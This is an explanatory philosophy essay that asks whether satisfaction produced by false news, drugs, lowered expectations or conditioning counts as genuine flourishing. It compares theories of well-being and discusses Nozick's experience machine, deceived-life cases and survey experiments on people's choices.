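# Whether Manipulated or Engineered Satisfaction Counts as Genuine Flourishing

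## What is being asked when satisfaction is engineered

Engineered satisfaction is satisfaction that someone deliberately produces by changing people's beliefs, feelings, desires or standards instead of their circumstances. A government can produce it with propaganda, a doctor with a drug, and a school with years of training. Philosophers disagree about whether such satisfaction adds anything to well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The dispute matters in practice because statistical offices now ask people how satisfied they are, and some economists want governments to base spending on the answers.

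The following city is invented. Every year its statistical office asks residents the question that the OECD (2025), an association of mostly rich countries, recommends for official surveys: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Zero means "not at all satisfied" and 10 means "completely satisfied". The average used to be 6 and is now 9. No real country comes near that. In the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), which rests on a somewhat different question about how people evaluate their lives, Finland came first with 7.764. The city could have got from 6 to 9 by any one of five routes:

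- (a) Better conditions. Residents are healthier, live in better housing and have more friends.
- (b) False news. The city's broadcaster reports that crime has halved, that the tap water is now clean and that everyone's pension is safe. None of this is true, and nobody finds out.
- (c) A mood drug. The waterworks secretly adds a drug that lifts people's mood and, with it, their judgement of their lives.
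- (d) Lowered expectations. A campaign persuades residents that damp flats and long illnesses are normal and that sensible people do not ask for more.
- (e) Conditioning from birth. Nurseries and schools train children to want exactly what the city already provides, much as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.

Only the first route changes anyone's health, housing or friendships. In all five cases, the residents sincerely approve of how things have turned out; they are not frightened of the interviewer or trying to please. Suppose also that their daily mood improves equally in every case, with no side effects. The improvement in mood is a separate assumption because the survey question does not measure mood. The OECD tells interviewers that the question calls for a reflective judgement, and it has separate questions about how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday.

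Conditioning raises average satisfaction over a generation, as trained children grow up and replace their elders, without any individual necessarily moving from 6 to 9. Whether these residents are better off therefore depends on how well off they would have been with an ordinary upbringing.

### Satisfaction, approval and well-being

Satisfaction is a person's positive feeling about, or judgement of, their own life. Approval is a favourable judgement of something else, such as an outcome, a policy or a system, and people can express it in words or with a rating. The two often go together, but a resident can be satisfied with her life and still vote against the mayor, or approve of the new hospital while her life is going badly.

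Well-being is different again, because calling someone well off is a value judgement about their life, which a description of their psychology does not settle. The everyday word "happiness" blurs this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates two senses of the word, a state of mind and a life that goes well for the person leading it, and attributes many bogus disagreements to writers who slide between them. A psychologist who finds that Utahans are happier than New Yorkers has not shown that they are better off. The entry also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before his diagnosis, because he now looks at it with gratitude. He can still believe, without being mistaken, that he is worse off.

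Well-being is also narrower than goodness. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood imagines a student who can either go on contentedly eating factory-farmed meat or give it up, which would somewhat harm her health and her friendships. Her life goes better for her if she keeps eating meat, but it is morally better if she stops, provided the moral reasons against eating it are as strong as he stipulates. Arguments about engineered satisfaction often rely on a feeling that there is something contemptible or sad about the city. That feeling may be justified even if the residents are not badly off.

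Heathwood also distinguishes things that are basically good for a person, meaning good in themselves, from things that are derivatively good, meaning good because of what they lead to. To tell them apart, he takes away a thing's usual effects and asks whether it still seems worth having. Winning the lottery does not seem worth having if the winner immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment. Engineered satisfaction removes the usual causes instead. It keeps the satisfaction without the health, housing and friendship that normally produce it, and the question is whether anything good is left.

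### Three questions, and the drug in the water

People who argue about such a city tend to confuse three questions. Is the satisfaction good for the people who have it? Did anyone wrong them in producing it? Is their approval evidence that the outcome is good?

The drug can benefit the city's residents and still wrong them. Anyone who believes that feeling good is all that makes a life go well must say that it benefits them, since by stipulation they feel better and suffer no side effects. But Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe an intruder who enters a bedroom and injects the sleeper with a little sterile saline, which has no effect she could notice, and the intruder still seems to have wronged her. The break-in might explain that wrong, but the waterworks breaks into no one's home and still seems to wrong people by altering their minds without their permission.

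If the residents instead read a full and accurate account of the drug, all vote for it, and each collect a prescription, the complaint about permission disappears. But the drug has the same effect on their feelings and still leaves their housing and health unchanged, so someone who judged the benefit by those things alone has no reason to revise that judgement. Nor does a judgement about benefit settle whether interference is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so one can hold that most people are wrong about what is good for them and also that nobody may interfere with how they live.

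The residents' approval is evidence that health and housing have improved only if they would have been less likely to approve without the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a city without the drug nine residents in ten would approve if health and housing had improved, and three in ten if they had not. A visitor who starts with even odds and hears one randomly chosen resident approve should raise the probability of improvement to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. In the drugged city, nine in ten approve whether or not anything has improved. The same calculation gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50 per cent, so the visitor has no new evidence either way about health or housing. She may have learned that the drug works. If good feeling is what counts, she has then learned of something good, so the third question partly depends on the first.

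Economists face a version of this problem whenever they treat what people choose, or would pay for, as a measure of what benefits them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, but they argue that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them. Most of the five routes look worrying by that standard. False news damages people's judgement by misinforming them, while the drug acts on the judgement itself. A lowered expectation changes what a rating means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness notes that a whole country might report high satisfaction only because its people have extremely low standards. The informed vote on the drug looks much less worrying, since residents cast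 it before the first dose and the drug cannot have produced it.

### Four theories and their first verdicts

Whether the satisfaction is good for the residents depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. A fourth answer, life-satisfaction theory, is more popular with social scientists than with philosophers.

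Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On Heathwood's formulation, every episode of pleasure is basically good for the person who has it, every episode of pain is basically bad, and nothing else is either. The value of an episode depends on its intensity and duration, and the value of a life is the sum of the values of its episodes. Pleasure here includes being glad that one's daughter has passed an exam, as well as enjoying food and sex. A hedonist therefore regards the new housing as a derivative good, worth having for how it makes people feel, and considers a drug that makes them feel equally good to be worth just as much. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience at all, is an extreme case of this implication.

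Life-satisfaction theorists hold that well-being consists in judging that one's life is going well overall, by whatever standards one happens to hold, rather than in feeling happy, as hedonists believe. Michael Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, gives the example of a painter who is miserable because of his poverty and constant rejections, but who emphatically judges that his life is going better than it would if he became an accountant. If accountancy would make him happier, a hedonist has to say that he would be better off as an accountant. A life-satisfaction theorist accepts the painter's judgement, because the appeal of the theory is that each person has the authority to decide what makes their own life go well. L. W. Sumner's version adds that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous. The plain version has no such requirement, so anyone who sincerely rates their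 life satisfaction as 9 has that level of well-being. Researchers can use the survey question without accepting this theory. Plant rejects the theory but still thinks the question is a useful proxy for well-being, partly because people can answer it in thirty seconds.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest, not just to believe they have. The residents who hear the false news wanted less crime and clean water, and they have neither. They presumably do want to feel cheerful, and all five routes satisfy that desire. Lowered expectations are harder to assess. If a resident has ten desires, six of them fulfilled, and the campaign talks her out of three of the others, she still has six fulfilled desires,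 but the proportion rises from 60 to 86 per cent. Desire theorists have to decide which figure matters. Conditioned residents do very well on either measure, since they want what the city gives them. Some desire theorists count only certain desires, such as those a person would have with full information, and their verdicts will differ from these. Plant argues that life-satisfaction theory is really a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. But the two theories seem to conflict in the false news case, because residents judge their lives a success although the things they want for those lives have not happened.

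Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical entries are friendship, knowledge, health and success. William Frankena's list, which Heathwood uses as a starting point, has eighteen entries, including freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some theorists explain what the entries have in common by appeal to human nature and think, like Aristotle, that a person does well by developing and exercising human capacities. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so an objective-list theorist can grant that the drug does the residents some good, though far less than better conditions would. On this view, false news might leave them worse off on balance, because it takes away knowledge.

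| Route to a 9 | Hedonism | Life-satisfaction theory | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Better conditions | Better off | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| (b) False news | Better off | Better off | Slightly: they wanted to feel better | More pleasure, less knowledge |
| (c) Mood drug | Better off | Better off | Slightly: they wanted to feel better | More pleasure, nothing else |
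| (d) Lowered expectations | Better off | Better off | Slightly, or more if giving up a desire counts as a gain | More pleasure, nothing else |
| (e) Conditioning from birth | Better off | Better off | Better off: they get what they want | More pleasure, perhaps less freedom |

The theories all agree about better conditions, though for different reasons. Such agreement is typical of ordinary cases. The Happier Lives Institute observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high well-being on any plausible theory. Hedonism and the plain life-satisfaction theory give the same verdict in every row of the table because both are mental-state theories, which hold that only a person's mental states make their life better or worse for them. On these theories, if two people have the same mental states, it makes no difference how those states were produced.

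### What "flourishing" adds

Many philosophers use "flourishing" as another word for well-being. In translations of Aristotle it often stands for *eudaimonia*, and it then tends to suggest the fulfilment of human capacities. In both uses it means more than feeling or reporting satisfaction, unless one already accepts a theory on which flourishing is nothing more than that. A hedonist, for example, can say without contradiction that the drugged city flourishes.

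The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in *Human Flourishing*, uses the word more broadly, to mean that "all aspects of a person's life are good", including their community and surroundings. His questionnaire has two questions for each of six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial stability. If the city's average on the life satisfaction question rose from 6 to 9 and the other eleven averages stayed the same, the overall score would rise by only a quarter of a point. The other questions give some protection against mistaking satisfaction for flourishing, but less than it seems, because they are self-ratings too. A drug that makes people rate their lives more highly could easily make them rate their friendships more highly as well.

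VanderWeele's concept of flourishing includes more than his questionnaire measures. He denies that a self-contained mafia boss is truly flourishing, however happy, because he thinks happiness is genuinely good only in someone of good character. He also thinks a person doing well in a corrupt environment may have some individual well-being without fully flourishing. A community's well-being is more than the average of its members', since it also includes good relationships among them, competent leadership, healthy institutions and a shared sense of purpose. By that standard, the broadcaster's lies directly harm the city's well-being, whatever their effect on the average.

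## The experience machine and the deceived life

Hedonism and the plain life-satisfaction theory both imply that the residents who hear the false news are better off. The best-known argument against such theories uses a case in which almost everything a person believes about her life is false. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate someone's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out for ten minutes or ten hours between periods to pick the next set. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Nozick asks whether his readers would plug in for life, and he expects them to refuse.

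Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and dropped the breaks between its two-year programmes. The breaks had been a distraction, because a person might refuse the machine simply to avoid them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that some people, when a researcher put the 1974 version to them, said that getting out every two years would be depressing. Both versions cover a lifetime, although summaries sometimes give the impression that the first lasted only two years.

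In both versions, the user also doesn't know she is on the machine, but only the 1989 version adds that she will not remember plugging in. Both let everyone else plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In the 1989 version, the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", which makes sabotage less of a worry. Nozick also made his question more precise. He asked whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, as it should if only inner experience mattered. Whether someone would prefer the machine to a life of torture is a different question.

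### Nozick's reasons for refusing

In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but Nozick calls someone who has spent years in the tank an "indeterminate blob" who is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Third, the machine confines its users to a world that other people have made up.

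Nozick then imagines further machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine could make the user brave and kind before she enters the tank, and a result machine could produce in the real world any result she would have produced herself. Nozick thinks something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them. He suggests that perhaps people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

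In the 1989 text, Nozick adds a case without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the child never detected, such as critics who only pretend to admire his art, a partner with secret lovers, and children who detest him. The deceived man enjoys his success because he thinks it is real, and he wants it to be real. Nozick also considers a tank in which everyone shares the same illusion, as the whole city shares the false news. He thinks this may be less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable.

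### From refusing to a claim about well-being

A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

1. People care about things besides how their lives feel from the inside.
2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters.
3. So there is more to well-being than how a life feels from the inside.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that the argument uses "matters" in two senses. It moves from what people care about to what matters, and then from what matters to what is good for them. The first step holds if something matters whenever people care about it, but the second holds only if whatever matters is good for the person. Since people can care about things that do them no good, the argument is invalid.

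One way to repair the experience machine argument is to claim that whatever nearly everyone wants for its own sake must be good for them. In response, Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes most people crave smoking for its own sake. The smokers get no enjoyment from smoking, neglect everything else and refuse a cure. Their desire to smoke is nearly universal, but smoking seems to do them no good.

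Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, makes a similar point with more familiar cases. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade cares more about his comrades than about his own well-being, and people admire him for sacrificing his well-being for them. A mental-state theorist can therefore agree that poets want to write poetry, not just have the experience of writing it, and still hold that writing it benefits them through its effects on their minds. Kawall also thinks most people would turn down an extremely happy and productive life in the real world if it meant never seeing their home, family and friends again. Refusing the machine might express the same loyalty and have little to do with the machine itself.

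The argument does better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the observations better than its rivals do. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out such a version, originally by Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. In shortened form it runs:

1. Life on the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
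3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If it is, then the felt quality of experience is not the only thing that is good for people.

This version has no gap in its logic, but it works only if the explanations in steps 3 and 4 are better than the alternatives. At step 3, people may simply be afraid of the machine or attached to what they already have. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests that they are calculating pay-offs and trade-offs rather than expressing intuitions about what is valuable. At step 4, people may value reality without benefiting from it, as Kawall's soldier valued his comrades. Weijers and Nicholls themselves think that survey experiments have undermined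 both step 2 and step 3.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, avoids these disputes by stating the argument without reference to people's choices. Plugging in would not be best for a person, but hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. This argument is valid, and neither premise concerns what anyone wants. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asked what people would choose only to make the first premise vivid. Fear of a power cut then becomes irrelevant, because one can ask how well life goes for someone on a machine that never fails. However, this version offers no argument for the first premise. Bramble thinks that Nozick took it for granted that most readers would find the premise intuitive, and that he was right to do so.

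### Which theories the machine threatens

Philosophers usually aim the argument at hedonism, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it applies equally to every other mental-state theory. If the woman in the tank would give her life a 10, the plain life-satisfaction theory implies that her rating is correct. A theory on which well-being consists in believing that one's desires have come true has the same problem, since the machine can supply that belief as easily as it supplies pleasure. Sumner's version of the life-satisfaction theory avoids the problem because it requires satisfaction to be informed.

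Desire theory also seems to avoid the experience machine objection, because most people want real friends and real achievements, which the machine cannot give them. But this depends on which desires count. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit distinguishes two views. Preference-Hedonism counts only a person's preferences about features of her life that she can detect by introspection. The Success Theory counts all her preferences about her own life. If her friends secretly despise her, this can be bad for her only on the Success Theory.

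Even the Success Theory implies that the machine, provided it works, would be best for someone who cares only about how her life feels. Bramble objects that when people meet someone who would happily plug in, they do not usually think "Oh well, it would be best for her". They think she is making a mistake, and not just about her own preferences. Nozick also says that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) likewise argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theory.

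A desire theorist can accept the implication and say that different things are good for different people. This is consistent, but it makes the harm of deception depend on what the victim happens to want. The false news harms a resident who wanted clean water, but not one who only wanted to feel safe when she turned on the tap.

### Two lives that feel the same

A different form of the argument compares two finished lives. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) describes the best-known example, from Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998). Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, successful companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and his community were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much that the company would soon be bankrupt.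 The two men had exactly the same experiences. If the second man's life nevertheless went worse for him, something besides experience affects well-being.

Roger Crisp has suggested a similar comparison with the machine. Two people, A and B, have lives that are indistinguishable from the inside from birth to death, but only A is in contact with reality. A hedonist has to say that they are equally well off. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp understands hedonism as the view that only its pleasantness makes a pleasure good, so contact with reality cannot make A better off than B.

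Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues that this is how philosophers should have been using the machine all along. As Weijers and Nicholls present his argument, nobody cares about or depends on B, who is in the machine, and the steps are:

1. A has more well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A does not have more well-being than B.
3. So hedonism is false.

Lin does not think this finally disposes of hedonism. He claims only that it gives people some reason to reject it.

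Comparing finished lives avoids most of the problems with asking "would you plug in?". Neither A nor B has to leave a family, overcome a fear of electrodes or exchange a familiar life for a strange one. Kawall's point about loyalty therefore no longer applies, and neither does the worry about status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Rowland cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer among those who have discussed that bias in connection with the machine. Lin's argument also has no premise about what anyone desires, so Silverstein's complaint about the word "matters" does not affect it.

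The first premise is less obvious than it may look, though. Bramble thinks the comparison is a much weaker objection than Nozick's, because he finds it much more intuitive that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that someone halfway through life would do best to plug in.

### Where the intuition might come from

Silverstein accepts that most people recoil from the experience machine, but he offers an explanation compatible with hedonism. A desire grows stronger when acting on it makes people happy and fades when acting on it makes them unhappy. Someone who takes up philosophy for pleasure can therefore end up wanting to do it for its own sake. Similarly, people who repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering come to want the truth for its own sake. Those who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it, so experience weakens the desire for happiness. The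 resulting attitudes serve people well in ordinary life, but on the machine being out of touch with reality never hurts, so Silverstein concludes that these attitudes are no guide there.

Silverstein says that people want many things besides happiness, and that past happiness explains how they came to want them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his explanation requires people to be motivated only by pleasure, which their refusal to plug into the experience machine seems to disprove, but his explanation has no such requirement.

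His further claim, that hedonism best explains why all desires lead back to happiness, is less convincing. Lin compares it to evolution. People may hold their values because those values helped their ancestors to reproduce, but that does not make their judgement that reproduction is good more reliable than their other judgements.

The more modest claim, that intuitions formed in ordinary life are unreliable in bizarre cases, is harder to answer. Bramble asks which intuitions would survive it, since the conviction that pleasure is good presumably has a history too. He also finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. The businessman's situation is not bizarre, but intuitions about it may also be unreliable. Weijers observes that the infidelities people know about are the ones that came to light and turned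 out badly. When people judge the businessman's life, they may be unable to forget what discovery would have done to him.

Moral judgements may also distort judgements about well-being, since plugging in means abandoning everyone who needs help. Silverstein thinks Nozick dealt with this by letting everyone plug in, but argues that other kinds of value are harder to remove. A life in a tank looks ugly and seems unworthy of a human being, but someone could think both and still believe that the life is going very well for the person living it. James Griffin insists that he prefers reality because it would make "a better life for me to live", but Silverstein complains that Griffin offers no argument for this.

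The businessman's case brings back the moral worry, because everyone around him treats him abominably. An invented case with no wrongdoer avoids that worry. A mathematician dies happy, believing she has proved the theorem she worked on for forty years, but her proof contains a mistake that nobody ever notices. Another mathematician has the same experiences, but her proof is correct. Many people will think the second life went better for the woman who lived it, and wrongdoing cannot be the reason, since nobody lied to the first mathematician. A hedonist can still reply that these people admire the second mathematician's achievement and mistake it for a benefit to her.

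### Reality at no extra cost

Weijers and Nicholls raise a different objection, the "freebie problem", to comparing lives with identical experiences. Because A and B have the same experiences, A gives up no pleasure by being in contact with reality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 95 per cent sure of hedonism and gives a 5 per cent chance to a theory that says contact with reality is worth 20 points of well-being. Choosing A's life then brings an expected gain of 0.05 × 20, or one point, with no possible loss. The reader should choose A's life even if she thinks it is probably no better than B's, so her choice is very weak evidence against hedonism.

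That is a good objection to asking people which life they would prefer, but it works less well against Lin, whose first premise is that A is better off. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should say that A and B are probably equally well off, whichever life she would pick. Weijers and Nicholls think that choosing a life and intuitively valuing it more highly are equivalent in most cases. People may well confuse the two, but the freebie does not explain why someone who has noticed the difference still judges A to be better off.

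Their remedy is to make the deceived life happier, so that choosing reality means giving up some happiness. Weijers tells the story of Jenny, a convinced atheist whose favourite pastime is discussing atheism with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes religious. He hides it from Jenny, keeps up the conversations for her sake and, because his new faith celebrates marriage, becomes a more attentive husband. Jenny never suspects anything, and the two die together in a balloon accident. In another version of her life, Fred takes up an online game instead, and Jenny is undeceived but less happy.

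Anyone who thinks the undeceived Jenny had the better life has to reject hedonism. But someone who thinks the deceived Jenny had the better life doesn't have to accept it. They might think the deception was bad for her but outweighed by the extra happiness, or that she benefited from having a better marriage, which a hedonist does not count as good in itself.

### What experience can supply

Some philosophers reject hedonism but still think that only experience matters. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends "experientialism", the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, of which pleasure is only one. He imagines a three-year-old who uses the machine to taste chocolate cake continuously for years. Her life is poor because it is narrow, and a lifetime of eating real cake would be just as poor. An adult who hears Bach's works for solo violin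 on the machine seems to lose nothing from the absence of a real violin. Kraut adds that readers absorbed in *Madame Bovary* are not in contact with a real woman either, and that a theory on which this counted against them would be philistine.

These examples show that some goods do not require contact with reality. But they are also cases where people mainly want the experience, and readers of *Madame Bovary* know that it is a novel. Friendship is a harder case, and Kraut explicitly leaves aside false friends who betray people behind their backs. If such examples do refute experientialism, his fallback is that there may be goods besides experience, but enough good experience is worth more than any amount of them. Experientialism would then be false, but this would make little practical difference.

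### The verdict on false news

The residents who hear the false news are far less deceived than the woman in the tank. Their jobs and friendships are real, and their false beliefs concern crime, water and pensions. But the comparison of identical lives applies to them too. Imagine a second city where people feel exactly the same because the news is true. It is hard to believe that their lives go no better than those in the first city, even if the dirty water there never makes anyone feel ill. That is a reason to think a 9 produced by false news is worth less than a 9 produced by better conditions, and that hedonism and the plain life-satisfaction theory are wrong to treat them alike. It is not a proof, since the intuition may have the sort of origin that Silverstein describes.

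The false news could still leave the residents better off than they were at 6. Kagan's example does not address this, because he compares his businessman with a man whose success was real, not with a man who knew his wife was unfaithful and was miserable about it. The city's residents had the same crime, water and pensions before the broadcasts began, so they have exchanged some true beliefs for a good deal of happiness. This is a trade-off like Jenny's, and comparing lives that feel the same from the inside cannot settle whether it is a good one. Even Nozick, who thinks happiness is not everything, calls it precious.

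The answer probably depends on what the false beliefs are about. On the Success Theory, a resident's own pension and the water she drinks clearly count toward her well-being, while the crime rate in districts she never visits may not. If the broadcasts have only made her cheerful about burglary figures on the other side of town, she has lost little and is plausibly better off than before. Her situation is much closer to the businessman's if the main satisfaction of her old age is having provided for her disabled son, and the fund meant to support him is empty.

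## What survey experiments found about machines, pills and deceived lives

Nozick never surveyed his readers, but surveys can test two claims in the best-explanation version of the argument: that the vast majority of people prefer reality, and that they do so because reality matters to them for its own sake.

The first claim holds for Nozick's own story. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. In *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a much shorter story about a tank and electrodes, and 71 per cent refused. Professional philosophers answered similarly in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 77 per cent said they would not enter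 the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

There are two main alternatives to the second claim. People may refuse because they do not accept the story's premises, or because they dislike change.

### Readers who do not believe the story

Weijers asked his students to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused showed "imaginative resistance", meaning they rejected something the story stipulates. Someone who worries that the machine will break down, for example, is not choosing between pleasure and reality. Another 10 per cent read something extra into the story, such as the machine being "scary or unnatural". The encyclopedia reasonably objects that a dislike of artificial experience is close to one of Nozick's reasons for refusing and should not count as a mistake.

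These answers cannot explain the whole majority. Excluding both groups and keeping every student who accepted the machine leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so nearly three-quarters still refuse. But people do not always know why they chose as they did, so their explanations are not fully reliable.

Rewriting the story to see whether the answers change is more informative. If imaginative resistance causes the refusals, they should become rarer when the story leaves less room for it. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) gave 140 American adults online a version in which they had already tried a machine and knew how convincing and enjoyable it was. They were asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on anyone else. A majority still favoured reality, but not a vast one: 58 per cent said they should not accept a permanent place, and 42 per cent said they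 should.

### People who are already plugged in

A dislike of change may be a case of status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives two examples of the bias from other research. When experimenters gave students a reward, randomly either a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10 per cent agreed to swap. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable but expensive service and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the service they were told they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

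Everyone who reads Nozick's story starts out in reality, so this bias would lead some people to refuse the machine even if they cared nothing for reality itself. If this bias explains the refusals, most people who learn that they have been on a machine all along should want to stay there, whereas people who value reality above all should want to leave.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) with 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each of three stories. In all three, a stranger explains that the student's whole life so far has been a simulation and offers to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

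- When the story revealed nothing about life outside, 54 per cent chose reality.
- When they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose reality.
- When they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent chose reality.

The 13 per cent figure comes from three of the 24 students whose story had them leaving the machine for prison. Writers often quote it alone, as if it were the general result of reversing Nozick's question, but someone can value reality highly and still not want to spend the rest of their life in a cell. The other two stories are fairer tests, and in both about half the students chose to leave. In De Brigard's fourth story, life outside was also nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

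These results suggest that the starting point matters, though the samples are small and De Brigard did not give any of his students Nozick's original story for comparison. They do not show that only the starting point matters. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard reversed the bias instead of removing it, so that it favoured the machine. Roughly half of De Brigard's students still chose reality.

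People may also have good reasons for staying where they are. Basil Smith, who ran similar surveys in 2011, argued that people who leave the machine lose their friends and their home, and that wanting to keep them is not a bias. Weijers then gave a further 101 people a scenario in which all their family and friends had already moved into separate machines and could no longer be reached. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent. He concludes that other people matter more than reality does.

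That conclusion is plausible, but it does little to support hedonism. Many critics of hedonism think reality is valuable largely because it contains real friends, so they too would have much less reason to stay in it once those friends were gone. The result does count against the idea that people refuse the machine out of attachment to reality in the abstract.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers's most careful attempt to avoid the bias asks readers to consider a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half on a machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for good, and he will not remember choosing. Both options are equally familiar to him, and the reader has no personal stake in the outcome.

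Of the 77 students who read this story, 55 per cent said the machine would be best for Boris. Acceptance was about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's story. Weijers attributes about 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for someone else, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally. He also found a 12-point rise in an earlier experiment when he divided Boris's past this way.

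With a sample of this size, 55 per cent cannot be distinguished from an even split, and Weijers claims only that the Boris story provides no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. But, as in Jenny's case, only choosing reality commits a respondent to a view about hedonism. People who send Boris to the machine may hold what Rowland calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism", the view that contact with reality is good for him but worth less than the extra pleasure. This would explain why De Brigard's students were much keener to leave for Monaco than for prison. If the 45 per cent who kept Boris in reality understood the story and answered the question, they reject hedonism.

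Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90 per cent) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people said in their explanation that the choice made no difference, that most said reality mattered in itself, and that indifferent people should have split evenly between the boxes. The explanations are good evidence, but the argument about an even split is weaker because of the freebie problem. Boris gives up nothing for reality, so even someone who is nearly indifferent has a reason to tick it.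 Adding an "equally good" box would not entirely remove the problem, since such a person might still tick "reality" just in case.

Stevenson also criticizes the earlier surveys for not letting respondents answer "I don't know" or report how hard they found the choice. A 55 to 45 split might therefore come from two firmly opposed groups or from a single group that was guessing.

| Situation | Who answered | Chose reality |
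|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Rewritten machine, best choice for oneself | 140 adults online | 58% |
| The same, but family and friends have plugged in | 101 adults online | 32% |
| Already on the machine, nothing known about life outside | 24 students | 54% |
| Already on the machine, rich artist outside | 24 students | 50% |
| Already on the machine, prisoner outside | 24 students | 13% |
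| Boris, much happier on the machine | 77 students | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 adults online | 90% |

### A pill instead of a tank

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes experiences pleasurable. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. When they instead offered a pill that improves a person's general functioning, 89 per cent accepted.

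More people may accept the pill than the machine because pills are familiar and tanks full of electrodes are not. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who take the experience pill still see the real world and meet real people, though they no longer have feelings that suit their situation. The higher acceptance might therefore show that people value contact with reality and accept artificial pleasure more readily when they can keep that contact. The pill differs from the machine in both its technology and what the user gives up, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Residents of the city with the drugged water also keep their real jobs and friends, so the pill figures are more relevant to them than the machine figures. But unlike Hindriks and Douven's participants, the residents cannot refuse the drug.

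Kelly Inglis's *The universal pure pleasure machine* (2021) describes a future in which everyone is plugged into a machine that provides pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this a good future to aim for, which Inglis regards as evidence against hedonism. But a future can seem bad for reasons other than the well-being of the people in it, so this question tests hedonism less directly than the one about Boris.

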